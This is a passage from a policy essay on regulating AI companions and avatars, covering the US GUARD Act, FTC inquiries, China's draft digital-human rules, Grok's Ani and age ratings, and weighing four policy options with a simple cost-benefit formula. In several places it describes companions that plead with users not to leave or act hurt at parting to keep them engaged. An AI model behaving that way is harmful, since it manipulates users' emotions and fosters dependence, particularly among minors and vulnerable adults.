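In the United States, federal action on companions has also focused on children. The GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. It defines companions by the friendship or emotional interaction they simulate. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including xAI, to explain how they approve characters, enforce age limits and test for harm before and after release. The orders are part of an industry study and don't accuse any company of breaking the law. The companies' answers could show whether they have tested how a face affects users.

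Courts may consider a companion's design even where no statute covers it. Duan and Wang's commentary for Han Kun describes a federal case in Florida in which the judge let a product liability claim against Character.AI proceed only where it concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its messages. An avatar is also a design choice, so a plaintiff could try the same argument about one, but would still have to show that it contributed to the harm.

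### China's draft rules for digital humans

China has also proposed a law that does depend on visual embodiment. In April 2026, its internet regulator published draft rules for digital virtual humans, defined as virtual images that simulate human appearance and have features such as a voice, behavior or personality. Reuters' *China proposes labelling digital humans and banning virtual intimacy for minors* (2026) reported that these characters would need a prominent "digital human" label and could not offer virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18. The consultation closed on 6 May, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the draft as still under consideration.

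The draft would apply to many characters that are not companions. According to Mondaq, it seems to cover the whole commercial chain in advertising, including brands. In a guide for retailers, *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, the lawyer 黄 counts 2D and 3D figures, including cartoon characters, as digital humans. An animated shop assistant could therefore need a label even if no customer talks to it more than once.

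The draft might also miss influential characters that don't simulate human appearance, such as the beluga whale in the sustainability experiment. It might exclude Rudy, Grok's red panda, for the same reason. A law about persuasion or attachment would need to cover animal characters too.

But the draft is mainly about other problems, such as people using someone's face or voice without permission. Duan and colleagues argue that China regulates digital humans separately because they bring different risks, including confusion about identity, and not because a visible form always makes emotional manipulation worse. They think users often project more emotion onto companions without a definite appearance, since a body leaves less to the imagination.

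They offer no experiments to support this, though it fits Walther's hyperpersonal model and some comments from Chen and colleagues' interviewees. They also write that the risk of dependence rises markedly when a character has the face of a particular person, such as a celebrity or a dead relative. If both claims are right, lawmakers should focus more on whose face a companion has than on whether it has one.

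The fines aren't higher for embodied companions either. CTILS's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) reports fines of 10,000 to 200,000 yuan, the same range as under the rules on human-like interaction. Both sets of rules would apply to a Chinese companion with a human avatar, so the avatar would add some duties about labels and personal data but wouldn't increase the existing ones.

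Labeling a companion as an AI may do little to prevent attachment. Duan and colleagues expect dependence to be much less likely when people know they are talking to a machine. But Vera knew that Theodore was an AI when she fell in love with him, and Replika's users know that it is an AI. Labels are still worthwhile because they prevent deception, but most of the attachments described earlier didn't depend on deception.

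### Ani and the limits of age ratings

When xAI added Ani to the Grok app in July 2025, the app was reportedly rated 12+ in Apple's store. That rating allowed only mild or infrequent suggestive themes, which does not fit a character with an adult mode and lingerie. Apple has since replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, but finer age bands help only if an app's rating reflects its content.

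Apple bases its ratings largely on developers' answers to a questionnaire, and each rating covers a whole app. Ani was added to Grok, which people mostly knew as a general chatbot. A parent who had approved Grok for homework in June would have had no obvious reason to look at it again in July.

An age rating also doesn't verify a user's age. xAI first offered Ani to paying subscribers, but a teenager can use a parent's subscription. Common Sense Media tested Grok's companions and found that the app didn't ask users to prove their age. Its testers also got explicit replies from Good Rudi, the child-friendly version of Grok's red panda, so a strict age limit on Ani alone would not have kept explicit content from children.

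China's measures would forbid a company from offering Ani to a 15-year-old as a virtual partner, whatever she looked like. SB 243 would allow the romance but require notices, breaks and measures against explicit images. These requirements apply only if the company knows the user is a minor, which gives it little reason to find out.

Some companies have gone further than American law requires. Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, and OpenAI trained Astra to refuse romantic role-play with minors. Both rules concern what the AI does in conversation, so they would apply equally to a character with a face. To enforce them, the companies must find out which users are under 18. The Stanford report that Linthicum summarizes favors age checks on the user's device over separate checks in every app, but says that no trusted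 third-party system exists to do this on a large scale.

### Four possible policies

Lawmakers or companies could apply the same rules to all companions, impose stricter duties on embodied ones, regulate particular features, or require a test before anyone adds a body. The table shows how each policy, on its own, would apply to a text-only romantic companion, an animated health coach and a sexualized character that teenagers can use.

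| Policy | Text-only romantic companion | Animated health coach | Sexualized character open to teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rules for every modality | Full duties | Full duties if it builds a relationship | Full duties, including any age limit |
| Stricter duties for any body | No extra duties | Extra duties | Extra duties unless the company removes the body |
| Duties for specific features | Duties if, for example, it acts hurt when users leave | Usually none | Duties, whether the sexual content is visual or written |
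| Test before adding a body | No test | Test | Test, but probably not with teenagers |

Applying the same rules to every companion is closest to current law, and it handles the first case well, because Vera's relationship with Theodore is romantic even though she communicates with him only by text. It would also distinguish the two versions of Laura, the exercise adviser, since the sociable one might count as a companion and the businesslike one probably wouldn't. The drawback is that a company could add a face to an approved companion without taking on any new duty, even if later trials showed that faces increase dependence.

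Stricter duties for any embodied agent would be easy to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a companion has a body but not whether a user depends on it. But the health coach would face more regulation than a text companion that sends messages begging its user not to leave. A company could also avoid the extra duties by hiding Ani's picture and keeping her erotic conversation. And lawmakers would have to decide what counts as a body. If a still picture is enough, the rule would cover almost any chatbot with a profile photo.

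Rules for specific features work better in all three cases because they restrict the coach only if it starts to behave like the other two. They can also account for embodiment. An animated character could express distress at parting by silently crying or looking away, and a test that grades only its words would miss this. The rule should therefore treat visual and verbal displays of distress the same way.

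Many societies already restrict minors' access to sexual material, and sexualized characters are another source of it. That is a reason to keep them away from teenagers whether or not faces make companions more persuasive. The question is much less settled for adults. Participants in the workshop behind the Stanford report disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play and where protecting adults becomes paternalism.

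Companies can get around a list of restricted features by using ones that aren't on it. For example, a companion barred from pleading with users could instead tell them the next day how quiet the evening was. Regulators would have to update the list, and they would face repeated disputes over what counts as "sexualized appearance", including details such as necklines.

Requiring companies to test before they give a companion a body would address the gap in the evidence. China's rules already come close to this. Companies must submit a safety assessment when they launch a service, add related features or make a major change through new technology, so adding an avatar might well trigger one. But the assessment covers things like safeguards, usage time, users' ages and complaints, and doesn't require companies to compare the companion with and without the new feature. A company could therefore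 complete the assessment without learning how its avatar affects users.

Testing would also do the least for minors, the most urgent case. Researchers would probably exclude them from a trial of emotional dependence for the reasons given earlier, so a test could show that Ani was fairly harmless to adults and leave her effect on 15-year-olds unknown. A minimum age would have to come from a separate rule. The text-only companion would not be tested at all, even if a new persona made it far more possessive.

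Common rules for all companions, with added duties for specific features, would handle the three cases best. Requiring large companies to test any major change to a companion's appearance, voice or persona would be a useful supplement. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) also favors assessing risks in advance, and argues that China's rules should base special protection partly on users' mental condition. That would protect some vulnerable adults whom an age limit misses, but companies would have to collect very sensitive information to identify them.

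### The case for acting before long trials exist

One argument for precaution is that a harmful avatar is easier to prevent than to withdraw. A company can release an avatar to millions of people in a day, whereas an adequate trial takes months. If regulators wait for the results, many users will already have bonded with their companion. Removing the avatar could then cause the kind of distress that followed Replika's 2023 update.

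Companies also have the best evidence and little incentive to publish it. If regulators must wait for outsiders to prove that avatars cause harm, a company benefits from keeping its experiments private. A duty to test reverses that incentive, because the company can't add an avatar until it has produced some evidence.

How much evidence a rule needs depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that avatars do serious harm, *h* the average harm per user if they do, *e* the share of that harm the rule would prevent, and *c* the cost of the rule per user, including whatever enjoyment or help people lose. The rule is worth having if

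*p* × *e* × *h* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*e* × *h*)

Weak evidence of harm can justify a cheap rule even when it can't justify an expensive one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm, if real, would average $20 per user per year and that either rule below would prevent all of it. A testing requirement that costs $2 per user per year is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 10 percent. Requiring an easy way to leave and banning companions from pleading with users to stay might cost only 20 cents, so a probability above 1 percent would be enough.

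The calculation can also exaggerate weak fears, because almost any rule passes if the imagined harm is large enough. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Sixth Tone, argued that emotional investment in these services can easily make users psychologically dependent and weaken their social skills. The trials of Replika and of warmer chatbots provide little support for such a strong claim about the average user. But these trials excluded children and couldn't rule out serious harm to a few adults, so caution about those groups is more reasonable than alarm about all users.

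### The case against regulating bodies

The main objection to separate rules for embodied companions is that such rules would miss much of the harm. Users of ChatGPT grieved for GPT-4o, which had no body, and the Stanford report calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category." A law aimed at avatars could also lead parents to believe that text companions are the safe choice, which nobody has shown.

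Supporters can reply that a rule about bodies could add to the rules for text rather than replace them, just as motorcyclists must wear a helmet and also obey the speed limit. That answers the complaint about gaps, but it doesn't justify the extra rule. Helmets are compulsory because there is good evidence about head injuries, and we lack comparable evidence about the effects of giving a companion a face.

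Rules that target embodiment could also burden useful agents. A sign-language avatar needs hands and a face, and an animated coach may help some patients, even if the average benefit in trials is small. China's own rules encourage companies to develop companionship for older people and care for children. Small developers would bear the greatest burden, because a trial that costs a large company a day's revenue could cost a start-up its whole budget. The CTILS analysis criticizes the digital-human draft for imposing the same obligations on small platforms as on large ones.

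Lawmakers could exempt agents that don't build emotional relationships, and require expensive tests only above a certain number of users. China requires an assessment from any service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, but it also requires one when a service of any size launches, so small companies aren't exempt. The drawback of a size threshold is that a start-up could harm its first 50,000 users before anyone required a test.

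California's experience shows that a rule can be too broad even if it doesn't mention embodiment. In 2025, legislators passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from giving children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Newsday reported that the technology industry warned of losing tools such as AI tutors, while James Steyer of Common Sense Media called the law "desperately needed". Governor Newsom vetoed it because it might amount to a ban on children's use of conversational bots, according to DLA Piper (2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, described his decision to veto it and sign the narrower SB 243 as largely a victory for industry lobbyists.

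A year later, Newsom signed a package of 13 laws to protect children from technology (Wiener, 2026, *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology*). The package limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If a companion's face harms children mainly by making them talk for longer, a time limit would reduce that harm even if the law didn't mention faces. It would help less if the face made each minute of conversation more persuasive.

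California's governor signed SB 867, a law about companion chatbots in toys, after the State Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1. Its main section is temporary, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). The law is the closest California has come to regulating companions' bodies, since it covers toys a child can hug, such as a talking bear. The robot studies give slightly more reason to single out physical bodies than faces on a screen, but because the law is about toys, lawmakers were evidently concerned with the age of users. A temporary rule makes sense when evidence is limited, provided that someone uses the time to collect more.

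The last objection is that companies would replace avatars with untested features. If a face required a costly trial and a voice didn't, a company might remove the face and give the companion a more seductive voice, or make its messages more emotional. In the example above, if these substitutes restored half of the harm, *e* would fall to 0.5, and the probability of harm would have to be 20 percent instead of 10 to justify the $2 rule. If the substitutes were worse than the avatar, *e* would be negative and the rule would do harm however little it cost.

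Regulators can reduce this problem by applying the duty to any major change, so that replacing a face with a new voice requires the same test as adding the face did. That removes the incentive to switch but makes the policy more expensive. Language models change every few months, and a company that had to run a month-long trial for each update would either stop updating its companion or spend a lot of time arguing that the changes were minor.
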